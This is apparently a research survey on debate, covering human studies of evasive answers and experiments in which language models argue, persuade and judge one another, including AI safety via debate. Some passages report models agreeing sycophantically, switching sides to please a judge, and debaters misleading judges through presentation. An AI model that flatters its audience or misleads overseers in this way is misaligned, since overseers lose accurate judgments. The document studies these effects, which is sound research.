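| 1, video | 333 | 88% | 39% | Told to check whether speakers answered: 69% after the dodge |
| 2, audio | 243 | 82% | 54% | Question about the War on Terror: 70% |
| 3, video | 275 | 84% | 67% | Halting answer to the right question: 84% |
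| 4, video | 288 | 85% | 39% | Question on screen: 88% after the dodge |

In the first study, the percentages in the two middle columns come from listeners who were given no special instructions. Listeners told to think about whether they liked the speakers did no better, with 25% recalling the question about drugs. Rogers and Norton suggest that people form an impression of a speaker by default, which leaves them less attention for checking whether the answer fits. Many of those who got the question wrong thought the speaker had been asked about health care.

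The dodge worked best when the topic of the answer was close to that of the question. An answer about health care was more noticeably off topic after a question about the War on Terror, and listeners then rated the speaker lower for trust, liking, honesty and ability. On a six-point scale, his average rating was 2.75 after that question, 3.28 after the question about drugs and 3.46 after the question about health care. In the third study, listeners rated him higher when he dodged fluently (3.24) than when he answered the actual question with pauses and "um"s (2.78).

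When the speaker dodged the question, keeping it on screen while he spoke raised the share of viewers who recalled it from 39% to 88%. That was close to the 95% who recalled it when it was on screen and he answered it. Nothing else Rogers and Norton tried improved recall after a dodge as much, and a debate organiser could easily display questions in the same way.

However, listeners may remember a question without noticing that the speaker dodged it. In the second study, listeners who remembered the question about drugs didn't rate the speaker lower than those who had forgotten it. They may have thought health care was a fair answer, or not minded the change of subject. The fourth study measured only recall, so it doesn't show whether seeing the question made anyone think less of the dodge.

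All four studies also used the same answer and the same pair of similar topics. Recall after the dodge was 39% in two of them and 67% in a third, although all three used the same video of it. Rogers and Norton show convincingly that listeners can miss an evasion, but we can't use their numbers to estimate how often listeners miss evasions in other debates.

### Judges who read transcripts

In The Jury Expert, a publication about trials, Rogers and Norton applied their findings to courtrooms. Jurors hear testimony as it happens, but a judge with a transcript can go back to the question. Before the first study, 48 other people read the answer about health care and chose which of the four questions it fitted best. Of these, 94% chose the health care question. So the mismatch with a question about drugs should be easy to spot on paper, at least for a reader who is looking for it.

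That task was much easier than judging a debate, because the readers had only one short answer and were instructed to match it to a question. A judge who reads many turns, each with several claims, could still lose track of which claims the debaters have answered. Telling listeners to check for dodges helped in the first study, but almost a third still chose the wrong question. Judges would probably do better if the disputed claim were printed next to each reply.

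The wording of that reminder matters. Rogers and Norton warn that captions in televised debates are often too vague, and that one like "the economy" might even help a speaker dodge the question. In the kettle debate, the label "return date" would make all of Karl's last turn look relevant. If the judge instead saw "6 March is the thirteenth day after delivery", she would notice that he never disputed the count.

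The penalty for silence is harder to generalise to trained judges. Some of them follow the convention that a dropped argument counts as granted, so they might penalise silence more than the Erfurt participants did. A judge who checks every claim independently might not penalise it at all. The participants also rated attitudes and intentions on a scale, while a judge has to pick an answer, so a modest shift in opinion could decide a close debate but make no difference to a lopsided one.

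Careful reading should help judges tell a good reply from a bad one. O'Keefe's review found that strong arguments had a bigger advantage over weak ones when audiences thought harder about the message. Many of the experiments behind this finding used topics that affected people personally to make them think harder, so these experiments don't show that training has the same effect.

A transcript can leave out the pauses that hurt the speaker who answered the actual question, but presentation can still affect the verdict. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports that changing how one side of an AI-written debate was presented moved the verdicts of 369 human judges toward that side by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), whichever side was right.

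The way judges take notes may also make a false claim harder to correct. Misinformation persisted more when people had thought of reasons to believe it, and a judge who works out one side's case before reading the reply does something similar. It isn't clear that this affects people who know a reply is coming, but a judge loses little by noting only what the first debater claimed and waiting until after the reply to consider why it might be true.

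## Experiments with language models: which arguments change a position

Experimenters can control what a language model reads more closely than what a human audience hears. They can remove the reasons from a message, attribute the same text to another author, or make a model give its answer before it starts writing its reply. The results seem to conflict. In some simulations, models accepted nearly every argument they read, while in Qian's debates they almost always kept their answers.

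### Accepting an argument one step at a time

In *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs*, Cau, Pansanella and colleagues (2025) had models debate the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle about whether a ship stays the same ship once its crew has replaced every part. They chose it because it has no scientific answer that the models might recite. Each simulation had 140 agents, all running on one of two small models, Mistral-7B or Llama-3-8B. A program assigned every agent an opinion on a statement, from 0 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). In each conversation, one agent argued for its opinion and the other had to accept, reject or ignore the argument. If it accepted, its opinion moved one step towards the speaker's.

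When the starting opinions were evenly spread, or when about half the agents started at each extreme, disagreement soon vanished and the population settled around "agree". The researchers ran every simulation with each of two opposite statements, one saying that the ship was still the same and one saying that it was completely different, and the population came to agree in both cases. If arguments about identity had determined the outcome, a population that came to agree with one statement should have come to disagree with the other.

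The February 2025 preprint describes the agents as agreeable and sycophantic, meaning they agreed too readily with whoever was speaking. The August 2025 journal version drops that explanation. In *Selective agreement, not sycophancy*, Cau and Pansanella (2025) say that agents were more likely to accept opinions that favoured the statement under discussion.

A simple calculation supports the second explanation. Suppose opinions are evenly spread and agents accept every argument. A neutral agent meets a more favourable speaker in three conversations out of seven and a less favourable one in another three, so its moves cancel out on average. Because either agent in a pair is equally likely to be the listener, the population's average doesn't drift, and everyone ends up near the middle. Now suppose agents accept 90% of arguments from more favourable speakers but only 20% from less favourable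 ones. The neutral agent then moves up by an average of 3/7 × (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.3 steps per conversation.

Mistral agents behaved similarly. Llama agents accepted most opinions. But when the population started at the two extremes, they accepted favourable opinions almost every time and unfavourable ones 28% to 98% of the time, depending on the opinions involved.

In a third starting condition, 101 agents strongly disagreed with the statement, 20 disagreed and 19 mildly disagreed. Mistral agents still drifted towards agreement, although none had started there. If agents had only ever moved towards a speaker, they could not have gone beyond "mildly disagree". Rejecting an argument presumably pushed them away from the speaker, as it does in a later version of the simulation. A mildly disagreeing agent that rejected a strongly disagreeing speaker's argument would then become neutral without hearing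 any argument for the statement. Llama agents mostly stayed on the disagreeing side.

### Whether fallacies persuade models

Cau and Pansanella also say in their preprint that logical fallacies play "a measurable role in driving opinion change". They labelled the agents' arguments with a classifier trained on examples of 13 fallacies. The most common types were fallacies of relevance, whose premises don't bear on the conclusion, and of credibility, which appeal to ethics or authority. The reported rates of opinion change after fallacious arguments ranged from 45% to 77% and were usually higher for Llama than for Mistral.

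It mostly seems to define these figures as the share of fallacious arguments after which the listener changed position, but one passage defines them as the share of all position changes that followed a fallacy. Under either definition, the figures can't establish an effect of fallacies without a matching rate for sound arguments.

Suppose speakers use a fallacy in 800 of 1,000 conversations and a sound argument in the other 200, and listeners change position 72% of the time in both cases. That makes 576 changes after fallacies and 144 after sound arguments, so four-fifths of the changes follow a fallacy even though the two forms are equally persuasive. If sound arguments worked 90% of the time, fallacies would be less persuasive, but 76% of the changes would still follow one.

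This matters most for Llama, which accepted most arguments anyway. The arguments were also repetitive. When Mistral agents started at the extremes, only 21 to 23% of the speakers' sentences were unique, so a few repeated arguments could account for much of the result.

The preprint cites an earlier study by Payandeh and colleagues (2023) that did compare sound and fallacious arguments. The study found that GPT-3.5 was more likely to be persuaded by the fallacious ones. Researchers could test this in the Theseus simulations by writing a sound and a fallacious argument for the same conclusion and randomly assigning one to each listener.

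### What "ignore" and "reject" did

The simulated agents could accept, refute or ignore a claim, but the prompt describes "ignore" inconsistently. It tells the listening agent that it may "IGNORE" its own original opinion, but the sentence the agent has to complete reads "I ignore your stance because". An agent following the first wording would give up its opinion, while one following the second would keep it. The preprint and the later version both use this wording, and the later version's program treats "ignore" as no change.

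An agent that completes the sentence gives a reason for setting the argument aside, which is a reply to it. The simulations therefore can't show when a model would leave a claim unanswered.

The later version, *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* (Cau, Failla and Rossetti, 2026), placed 100 agents in a network where each talked only to its neighbours, and varied how often neighbours came from the same side. Every agent started out either strongly agreeing or strongly disagreeing that the ship was the same. An agent moved one step towards the speaker when it accepted an argument and one step away when it rejected one.

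Under these rules, Llama 3.2 3B agents soon left the extremes when the two sides mixed freely, and most ended up agreeing or mildly agreeing. Gemma 3 4B agents barely changed their opinions in 100 rounds, whatever the network. But an agent at the end of the scale cannot become more extreme, so rejecting an argument has the same effect on its opinion as ignoring it. If the Gemma agents had started with moderate opinions, the same replies might have driven them apart. The researchers did not test a version in which rejection leaves opinions unchanged.

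Gemma agents did change position once the prompt told them how opinions were distributed among their neighbours, even though it gave them no new argument. If most neighbours leaned towards the speaker's side, agents with low opinions almost always accepted a high-opinion speaker's view.

Cau and colleagues found that, with this information, ten strongly agreeing Gemma agents could even win over many of the other ninety, but only in a network where nobody had a neighbour from their own side. Each of the ninety then had only strongly agreeing neighbours, so the minority looked like a majority to the agents it had to convince.

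### Disagreeing without changing the answer

A program assigned the Theseus agents their opinions, whereas the models in Qian's experiment formed their own before debating in groups of two or three. Some groups consisted of copies of GPT-5.6 Terra, some combined three GPT-5.6 models, and some combined Terra with two models from other developers, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling. The friendly instructions were to seek common ground, and the hostile ones were to stress-test every position and avoid agreeing without a substantive reason.

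Qian analysed the debates in five layers:

| Layer | What Qian measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | The agreement label a model gave its own reply | "Strongly agree" on 70.7–96.3% of replies under friendly instructions and 9.5–19.3% under hostile ones |
| B | Whether an outside model, reading only the exchange, chose the same label | The same for 81.8–92.2% of replies |
| C | Whether the model's answer changed at a turn, in pairs | Changed in 4.1–5.2% of comparisons |
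| D | How strongly two of the models held their answers and positions | Answers stayed nearly certain; one model endorsed its earlier position less |
| E | Whether the last answer matched the first | The same in 92.2–96.6% of comparisons |

The percentages are ranges because the groups differed. In pairs of copies of the same model, hostile instructions mostly turned strong agreement into "leaning agree". Pairs of models from different developers chose "leaning disagree" in 43.7% of hostile turns, compared with 12.0% for copies. Only 9 of 7,797 replies were labelled "strongly disagree".

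Layer B shows that the instructions changed the text of the replies as well as their labels. The outside model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, saw neither the labels nor the instructions, yet it found more disagreement in the text of replies whose labels indicated more. It was less reliable on half-hearted agreement, reading about a fifth to a quarter of the replies labelled "leaning agree" as strong agreement.

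Layer D measures changes too small to alter an answer. Before a turn, Qian asked Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling to rate their own earlier position statement on a seven-point scale, once after they read the other model's argument and once after they read neutral filler of about the same length. Qwen's most likely rating dropped from "completely agree" to "mostly agree" in 46 of 55 cases when the other model had disagreed with it, but in only 1 of 87 when the other model had strongly agreed. Inkling's rating stayed at "completely agree" in 44 of 52 cases after disagreement. But the probability of the survey answer each model already held hardly changed after disagreement, rising by 3.0 percentage points for Qwen and falling by 1.3 for Inkling.

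An opposing argument reduced Qwen's support for the earlier statement, including its reasons, but did not change the conclusion. Similarly, Rosa gave up a premise in the kettle debate but kept defending the answer.

The figures for layers C and E make the models look firmer than they were, because most turns gave them no reason to change. Even without a tone instruction, they strongly agreed with 64.7 to 92.4% of the messages they answered. Qian's breakdown of the paired debates makes it possible to count only the turns in which the other model had just labelled its reply "leaning disagree". Models switched in about 12% of those turns when the two came from different developers, and in 20 to 25% in the other two kinds of pair. Each kind of pair had only 77 to 176 such turns.

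Disagreement had less effect when a model was told to disagree. Qian privately instructed one member of a mixed pair to argue against the message it was answering. The share of recipients that replied "leaning disagree" rose from 25.7% to 76.0%, but the share that switched answers rose only from 6.4% to 7.7%. The instruction gave the challenger no new information. In one exchange without this instruction that did change an answer, the other model had pointed out how people ordinarily read the survey question. Qian suggests giving debaters different information or tools instead of telling them to disagree.

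### The parts of a message that carry influence

A model sometimes changes its answer just because someone asks it again, so a switch after an argument isn't necessarily due to the argument. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) therefore tested each question under two conditions. In the debate condition, three copies of one model answered independently, read one another's responses and answered again, for three rounds. In the reflection control, each copy saw only the question and its own earlier response, for the same number of rounds. The 2,400 questions covered knowledge and reasoning, moral judgment, and requests that a model might have to refuse. The models were Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, all small enough for the researchers to inspect and alter their internal workings.

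To find out which part of a message mattered, they took cases where another copy had given a different answer and showed the reader only part of its message. One version contained just the final answer. Another contained the reasoning with the final line removed. They then measured how far each version shifted the reader from its own answer X towards the other copy's answer Y:

m = log p(Y) − log p(X)

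On Qwen, the bare answer raised m by 0.59 and the reasoning raised it by 1.31, which is 69% of the two effects combined. A rise of 0.59 multiplies the ratio of p(Y) to p(X) by about 1.8, and a rise of 1.31 by about 3.7. If the reader initially gives X ten times the probability of Y, the reasoning alone reduces that to 2.7 times, and both parts together reduce it to 1.5 times, so X is still its answer despite the large shift.

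Reasoning's share was somewhat smaller on Gemma, at 60%. On moral and political questions, it was between 66% and 70% on all three models. On Qwen, the effects of the answer and the reasoning added up. On Llama, the complete message had 0.69 more influence, on the same scale, than the two effects added together, as though the answer and the reasoning strengthened each other. On Gemma, it had 0.43 less, as though they partly overlapped.

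The 69% probably overstates the effect of the reasoning itself, because deleting the last line doesn't hide the answer if the reasoning has already reached it. For example, a message that ends "so 6 March is the thirteenth day, and the shop allows fourteen" still implies the answer. The split also doesn't compare good reasoning with bad, so it shows that models respond to more than a bare verdict, but not that they respond to the quality of the reasoning.

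Batra and colleagues also kept the text the same and changed what the prompt said about its source. In one test they relabelled a response from another copy of the model as the reader's own. In another they described the author as a tenured professor or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown track record on similar questions. The table shows how far each change moved m.

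| Change | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label another copy's text as the reader's own | +0.75 | +1.09 | +1.30 |
| Move the text elsewhere in the prompt | −0.02 | +0.02 | −0.03 |
| Describe a strong track record instead of a poor one | +0.56 | +0.88 | +1.91 |
| Describe a professor instead of an ordinary person | +0.08 | +0.01 | +0.79 |

All three models gave more weight to a record of being right than to a title, which is sensible. A professor with a poor record had less influence than an author with no description. But the record was a few words that nobody had to substantiate, and Gemma gave those words more weight than a label marking the text as its own. A debater allowed to write its own introduction could gain influence without improving its argument.

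### Answers that come before the reasons

In a debate transcript, a model that changes its answer usually works through the other side's argument before giving the new one. Batra and colleagues tested whether the decision really follows the reasoning. They took responses in which a model had changed its answer, returned to the point where it had read the others' messages but written nothing, and made it choose an option immediately.

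When Qwen changed its answer during debate, the forced answer already matched the eventual new answer in 65.4% of cases, compared with only 22.3% during reflection. The figures were 52.4% and 35.4% for Llama, and 48.5% and 12.6% for Gemma. Adding neutral filler before the forced choice hardly affected Qwen's result, but adding reasoning about an unrelated question reduced the gap between debate and reflection from 43.0 percentage points to 4.6, so the early choice was easy to disrupt.

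In many of these changes, the model wrote its reasons after making the choice they appear to justify. A sentence such as "You are right about the leap year, so I now think the answer is no" may accurately describe what changed the model's answer, or it may justify an answer the model had already picked up. The model could still have weighed the other side's reasons while reading them, so this doesn't prove blind copying. In a third to a half of the changes, the forced answer differed from the final one, so the model reached its final answer only while writing.

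### Agreement without independent support

These individual changes barely improved the group's accuracy. After three rounds, the majority answer was correct 1.2 percentage points more often than the initial majority answer on Qwen and Gemma, and 0.5 points more often on Llama, a gain too small to distinguish from zero. All three copies also agreed on a wrong answer more often after debate than after reflection, by 3.1 points on Qwen, 7.4 on Llama and 3.6 on Gemma.

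These results are compatible because a third copy that joins two mistaken ones leaves the majority answer unchanged but removes the dissent that might have prompted someone to check it.

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect small gains from debate. It models an agent's belief as weights on the possible answers, and each time the agent hears an answer during debate, that answer gains weight. Under this model, the agent's belief in the right answer is a martingale, meaning that its expected value after the next step equals its current value.

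Suppose an agent has 3 units of weight on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one, so it answers correctly 60% of the time. It hears one answer from an equally good peer and adds a unit of weight to it. With probability 0.6 the peer is right and the agent's belief in the right answer rises to 4/6. With probability 0.4 the peer is wrong and that belief falls to 3/6. On average it is

0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.6

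which is where it started. Voting does better. If three such agents answer independently, at least two are right 64.8% of the time. But if they talk until they are always right or wrong together, the vote is right only 60% of the time and its advantage has gone.

The calculation assumes that right and wrong answers are equally persuasive. Debate can help if the arguments for right answers are better and the agent gives them more weight. Suppose a right answer gets 2 units of weight because its argument is convincing, while a wrong one still gets 1. The average then rises to 0.6 × 5/7 + 0.4 × 3/6, or 62.9%. It would fall if wrong answers had the more convincing arguments. Whether debate improves on the agents' own answers therefore depends on whether agents can distinguish good arguments from bad ones.

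Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, tested whether language models can debate, using logic puzzles whose solutions can be checked. They found that valid reasoning was the best predictor of improvement, but that pressure from a majority suppressed independent corrections.

Batra and colleagues' results could reflect the same pressure, but random copying would produce similar ones. Among groups that began with two copies against one and were unanimous after three rounds, the original majority had won in 73 to 83% of cases. If each agent had adopted the answer of one of its two peers at random in every round, the original majority would have won in 78% of the groups that became unanimous within three rounds. The neighbour experiment with Gemma is better evidence of majority pressure, because it changed only the information the agent had about other agents' opinions.

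Batra and colleagues also estimated how much independent judgment survives a long debate. If ρ is the correlation between the agents' errors, three agents are worth

n = 3 / (1 + 2ρ)

independent voters. With ρ = 0 they count as three, and with ρ = 1 as one. On questions where the copies had first disagreed, twelve rounds of debate left them worth 1.02 to 1.07 voters, which means a correlation of at least 0.9. After twelve rounds of reflection they were still worth 1.70 to 2.10. By then, 94 to 99% of the debating groups that had started out divided were unanimous, compared with about 36% of the reflecting ones. Someone who sees three models agree after a long debate has learned little more than if one of them had answered.

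### Why models look both pliable and stubborn

The experiments counted different things as a change of position, under different conditions:

| Experiment | Where positions came from | What counted as a change |
|---|---|---|
| Theseus simulations | A program assigned them | One step on a seven-point scale |
| Qian | Models chose them before the debate | A different survey answer |
| Batra and colleagues | Models chose them before the debate | A different final answer, compared with reflection |

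How a model came to hold its position probably matters a great deal. A model that a program has told to strongly disagree may have no inclination to defend that view, and the Theseus prompt gives it no reasons of its own to repeat. *Disentangling interaction and bias effects in opinion dynamics of large language models* describes pairs of models whose opinions typically converged on a particular point for each topic, usually after a single round. Models that started further from that point moved further, and some departed from their assigned opinion before the discussion began. A model that returns to its usual view after one argument looks persuaded, though almost any argument might have had the same result.

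Models also tend to stick to an answer once they have stated it. Qwen3.8-27B gave the option it would go on to choose an average probability of 45.9% when it had read only the question, and 93.0% when the text it read included its own answer. Qian attributes the increase to having stated an answer, not to the debate. This fits Batra and colleagues' finding that the models they tested gave extra weight to any text labeled with the model's own name.

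The studies also differ in how large a change must be to count. After pushback, Qwen3.8-27B moved one step on a seven-point scale, from completely to mostly agreeing with its earlier position, in 84% of cases. The Theseus program would have recorded steps of that size as accepted arguments, whereas Qian recorded hardly any changed answers. The scales don't measure quite the same thing, since Qwen was rating its own statement, but the same responses can look like near-universal acceptance on one scale and almost no change on the other.

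Even a small chance of switching positions also adds up over repeated exchanges. The Theseus agents had 30 rounds of conversations, while each of Qian's paired models replied only twice. If a model had an independent 5% chance of switching in each round, its chance of switching at least once would be 10% over two rounds and 79% over 30.

The remaining conflict is between Qian's stable answers and the near-unanimity that Batra and colleagues found after twelve rounds. The unanimity figure covers only groups that disagreed at the start, while Qian's covers every comparison, including the many in which nobody had objected. For example, if 90% of models never saw an opposing answer, 95% of answers would stay the same even if half of the models that did see one changed theirs.

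The models that changed position most readily were small. The Theseus agents ran on models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and *Disentangling interaction and bias effects* also reports that smaller or less capable models seemed to shift more. But size can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma 3 4B was among the smallest models in any of these experiments and hardly shifted until it was shown its neighbours' opinions.

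## Experiments on roles: assigned sides, cooperation and duties to reply

Qian's hostile instructions affected what models said much more than what they answered. Instructions can also give a model a role, such as defending a particular side or working with the other debater. Several experiments have tested whether such roles change how models treat a sound point from the other side.

### What a debater gains by conceding

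In the kettle debate, Karl makes a sound point about the leap year. The table shows what Rosa could gain from each response under three arrangements.

| Rosa's role | If she accepts the point | If she refutes it | If she ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defend an assigned side | She helps Karl, unless she has another argument | She gains only if the judge misses the flaw in her reply | She gains if the judge doesn't notice, and loses if silence counts as acceptance |
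| Defend her own answer, and revise it if she wants to | She can correct a mistake, or drop a right answer that has other support | She keeps her answer, right or wrong | She keeps her answer and saves time |
| Find the best joint answer | She and Karl can move on to what is still in dispute | She wastes time and may mislead Karl | She leaves a useful fact out of the joint answer |

Finding the best answer is different from reaching agreement. If Rosa only wants to agree with Karl, she gains by accepting anything he says, sound or not.

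The models in the experiments below received instructions but no rewards for following them. The results therefore show how models act when a prompt describes a role. Training them to win could have different effects.

### Choosing the unstated premise of an argument

Ku and colleagues compared debaters who were assigned a side with debaters who chose their own. Each test item had a claim, a reason and two candidate premises, only one of which correctly linked the reason to the claim. In one item, the claim was that young people's votes matter and the reason was that all votes matter. The candidate premises were "Many young people vote" and "Many young people don't vote".

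Two copies of GPT-4o-mini debated each of 444 items, either taking turns or writing at the same time. Each debate ended when they agreed on a premise or after ten rounds.

| Arrangement | Correct when taking turns | Correct when writing at the same time |
|---|---|---|
| Each copy defends an assigned premise | 69.8% | 72.1% |
| Each copy defends the premise it chose | 86.9% | 84.5% |

A single copy got 79.3% of items right. When copies took turns, those that chose their own premise solved 49 items that the single copy got wrong and failed on 15 that it got right, while those with assigned premises solved 35 and failed on 77. Turn-taking made no significant difference, whether premises were chosen or assigned.

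Ku and colleagues blame the loss on rigid rhetoric. One model with the weaker premise opened with "It must be true that" and then persuaded the other copy. But the assigned sides were only a starting point, because the prompt told both copies to put agreement first in later rounds and to acknowledge stronger reasoning.

The scoring also put assigned sides at a disadvantage. A debate that ended without agreement counted as wrong. Copies with assigned premises always started out disagreeing, while copies that chose for themselves could agree immediately. Ku and colleagues don't report how many debates ran out of rounds. If 53 of the 444 turn-taking debates with assigned premises did, the remaining 391 would have been right 79.3% of the time, the same as the single copy.

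It is also unclear how much of the gain from free choice came from debating. Ku and colleagues argue that repetition can't explain the gain, because raising the limit from 5 to 20 rounds made no significant difference. But the higher limit would make no difference if most debates ended within five rounds. A reflection control, or a vote among several independent answers, would have been a better test.

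### Arguing against one's own answer

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested whether models argue better for an answer they already hold. They asked o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash 300 questions without an agreed right answer, mostly moral dilemmas. They asked each question five times, then reworded it, and kept the 145 that all four models answered consistently. The models then debated one another in front of a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

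When both debaters wrote at the same time, every pair of models argued both sides of each question. Carro and colleagues rated persuasiveness with Elo scores, which are also used in chess and depend on whom a player beats. All four models scored higher when they defended their own prior answer. Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

Another possible explanation is that the debaters and the judge tended to prefer the same answers. On average, the judge chose the same side of a question in 84.5% of verdicts, whichever model defended it. If the debaters' prior answers had always matched the judge's preferred side, models defending their own answer would have won 84.5% of the time even if they argued equally well for both sides. Such a match is plausible because the researchers kept only questions on which the models' answers were stable,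 and many of these may have had one side that most models favour.

Carro and colleagues also had GPT-5-chat compare pairs of arguments that each of the four models had written for and against its own answer. For all four, GPT-5-chat rated the arguments against the model's own answer as clearer and more relevant. These arguments also tended to contain more evidence and attack the opponent more. Assigning a model to argue against its own answer may therefore lead it to refute more of what the opponent says.

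The side that persuaded the judge less often made the arguments that scored better. The researchers suggest that defending a view one doesn't hold takes more effort and produces more elaborate arguments, as lying seems to do in people, though they doubt how far this applies to AI systems. A debater on the less popular side may also have more objections to answer.

A model that can choose its side doesn't always defend its own answer. Before the turn-taking debates, Carro and colleagues asked one model to choose a side and described the judge as likely to reject that model's answer. Models often switched to the side the judge supposedly preferred, but they rarely abandoned their own answer when they had no description of the judge.

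The second speaker won significantly more than half of the turn-taking debates in five of the six pairings. This speaker could read the other's latest argument before replying and had the last word, as Karl did. But the model that chose its side seems to have spoken first. It had often given up its own answer to please a judge with a certain personality, although the real judge had instructions to be objective. The first speaker may therefore have lost partly because it picked the side the real judge liked less.

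### Debaters who must test both sides

In the kettle debate, both debaters could have checked the shop's terms and told the judge what they found. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, wrote a prompt meant to encourage this. Each debater still has an answer to defend, but it has to:

- name two to four checks that would settle the dispute, and apply them to both sides
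- support its claims with exact quotations from the task
- state the opponent's strongest correct point, and either adopt it or explain its limits
- name a possible flaw in its own argument
- give its current answer and its confidence in that answer

The debaters had to decide whether a response written by GPT-4 contained an error. Chen and colleagues compared this "collaborative" debate with a competitive one, in which each debater tries to convince the judge of its assigned answer, and with one in which the debaters try to agree. They scored each method with F2, which combines precision (the share of reported errors that are real) and recall (the share of real errors that the method reports), and gives recall more weight:

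F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall)

The table gives the average F2 over ten runs, as a percentage. The model named first in each pair also served as judge.

| Debaters | Collaborative | Seeking agreement | Competitive | Better debater alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B | 83.5 | 82.1 | 62.1 | 81.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o-mini | 83.1 | 82.4 | 71.0 | 81.0 |
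| GPT-4o-mini and Mistral-Small | 79.4 | 76.9 | 42.9 | 81.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B and Mistral-Small | 79.8 | 77.2 | 60.8 | 77.3 |

The collaborative prompt beat the competitive prompt by 12 to 37 points but the agreement-seeking prompt by only 0.6 to 2.6. When GPT-4o-mini debated the much weaker Mistral-Small, collaboration did slightly worse than GPT-4o-mini alone. In a separate test, two copies of GPT-4o-mini also did slightly worse than one alone, so the method seems to need debaters who make different mistakes.

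In a single run of competitive debates with GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1, the average F2 fell to 25, and the judge missed most of the errors. One cause was that competitive debaters argued about every response, even when both had initially found an error, so one of them had to deny it. Collaborative debaters argued only when their initial answers differed. When Chen and colleagues let competitive debaters skip the agreed cases too, their scores improved but stayed below those of the collaborative debaters, even when the collaborative debaters argued about every case. This is the study's best evidence that the instructions themselves matter.

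A baseline that assigns disagreement more directly also did badly, with an average F2 of 32 to 69 in Chen and colleagues' tests, depending on the models. *Should we be going MAD?* (2023) reproduces a version of this method in which the second debater's prompt begins "You disagree with my answer", whatever the first debater has said.

However, much of collaboration's advantage over competition could come from the judge being quicker to report errors, rather than better at finding them. About 62% of the GPT-4 responses contained errors. A program that marked every response as containing an error would have a precision of 0.62 and a recall of 1, so its F2 would be 5 × 0.62 / (4 × 0.62 + 1), or 89%. That is higher than the average for any debate method in the study. The program's F1, which weights precision and recall equally, would be about 77%, compared with 74 to 78% for collaborative debate.

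Mathematics problems avoid this difficulty because a model can't get them right by always giving the same answer. On GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, two small models with a budget of 16 calls solved 90.6% when collaborating, 87.8% when seeking agreement and 56.4% when competing. The better model solved 90.8% alone. These figures again suggest that the competitive role lowers accuracy, but not that collaboration works better than using one good model alone.

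The results do not clearly show which part of the collaborative prompt helps. Without the quotation, confidence and self-criticism requirements, the average F2 on GPT-4 responses fell only from about 86.2 to 85.6. In the main results, agreement-seeking debate between the same two models scored 85.0 or 85.5, depending on which of them judged. Chen and colleagues did not separately remove the instruction to adopt valid points, the part of the prompt that matters most for whether a debater concedes.

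They also offer a theoretical explanation. If debaters only want to win, their messages may contain no information about the truth, in which case a perfectly rational judge would do no better than without a debate. It would also do no worse, because it could ignore the debaters. The theory therefore can't explain the large losses without also assuming that the judge believes misleading arguments. Collaboration does better in the theory partly because the theory assumes that the debaters' goal is to inform the judge, whereas prompting debaters to do this doesn't guarantee that they will.

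### Quoting a claim without conceding it

A rule can make a debater address a claim without encouraging the debater to accept it. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, held 60 debates among ten models on six policy motions. Each side gave an opening speech, a rebuttal and a closing speech. In the rebuttal, a debater had to quote the exact claim it was answering and argue against it. AI judges were supposed to track dropped arguments.

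After each speech, the models privately stated how likely they thought they were to win.

| Condition | After opening | After rebuttal | After closing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two different models | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% |
| Two copies, told the opponent is equally capable | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% |
| Two copies, also told the chance of winning is exactly 50% | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% |

Only one side can win a debate, so the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning should add up to 100%. By the end of debates between different models, they added up to about 167% on average. In 61.7% of those debates, both sides put their own chances at 75% or more.

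The timing of the question may have contributed, because each debater stated its confidence after writing its own speech but before reading the opponent's speech from the same round. After the rebuttal, for example, it had seen two of its own speeches but only one of the opponent's. A debater that didn't account for the unseen speech would overestimate its chances. But both sides were in the same position, so the timing can't justify their both expecting to win.

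Models were less overconfident when prompted to consider why their opponent might win as well as why they themselves might. Their confidence rose by only 3 percentage points during a debate, compared with 10 to 11 in most of the other conditions.

The rule required a counterargument after every quotation, so the duty to quote didn't encourage concessions. If Rosa had debated under it, she would have had to quote Karl's point about the leap year and then look for something wrong with it. With an assigned side, she would also have had little reason to admit that he was right. A duty to reply can allow agreement, as in Wu and colleagues' logic-puzzle debates, where each model had to state which others it agreed and disagreed with, and why.

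The confidence figures also measure how strongly debaters expect to persuade the judge, which can differ from their own position. Rosa could privately accept that the return is late and still expect to persuade the judge that it isn't. Prasad and Nguyen had no comparison group without the duty to quote, so they can't show whether the duty made debaters more or less willing to concede.

The verdicts also don't show whether debaters lost because they dropped an argument. The AI judges often disagreed with one another, and sometimes gave different verdicts on the same transcript. The side opposing the motion won about 70% of the time, although the researchers had tried to choose balanced motions.

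### Mixing agreeable and independent agents

Debaters in a peer debate have to concede sometimes to be corrected, but those that concede too easily may abandon a right answer. In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) used eight instructions to look for the best mix of more and less agreeable debaters. The "troublemaker" at level 1 had to put accuracy first even if that meant disagreeing, while the "peacemaker" at level 8 had to please the other agents even at the expense of accuracy.

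They tried every combination of levels in pairs of models answering common-sense questions. Two copies of Qwen3-32B got between 82.0% and 83.9% right, and did worst when both were peacemakers. Qwen3-32B paired with Llama-3.3-70B got between 79.0% and 82.1% right, and did best when both were troublemakers.

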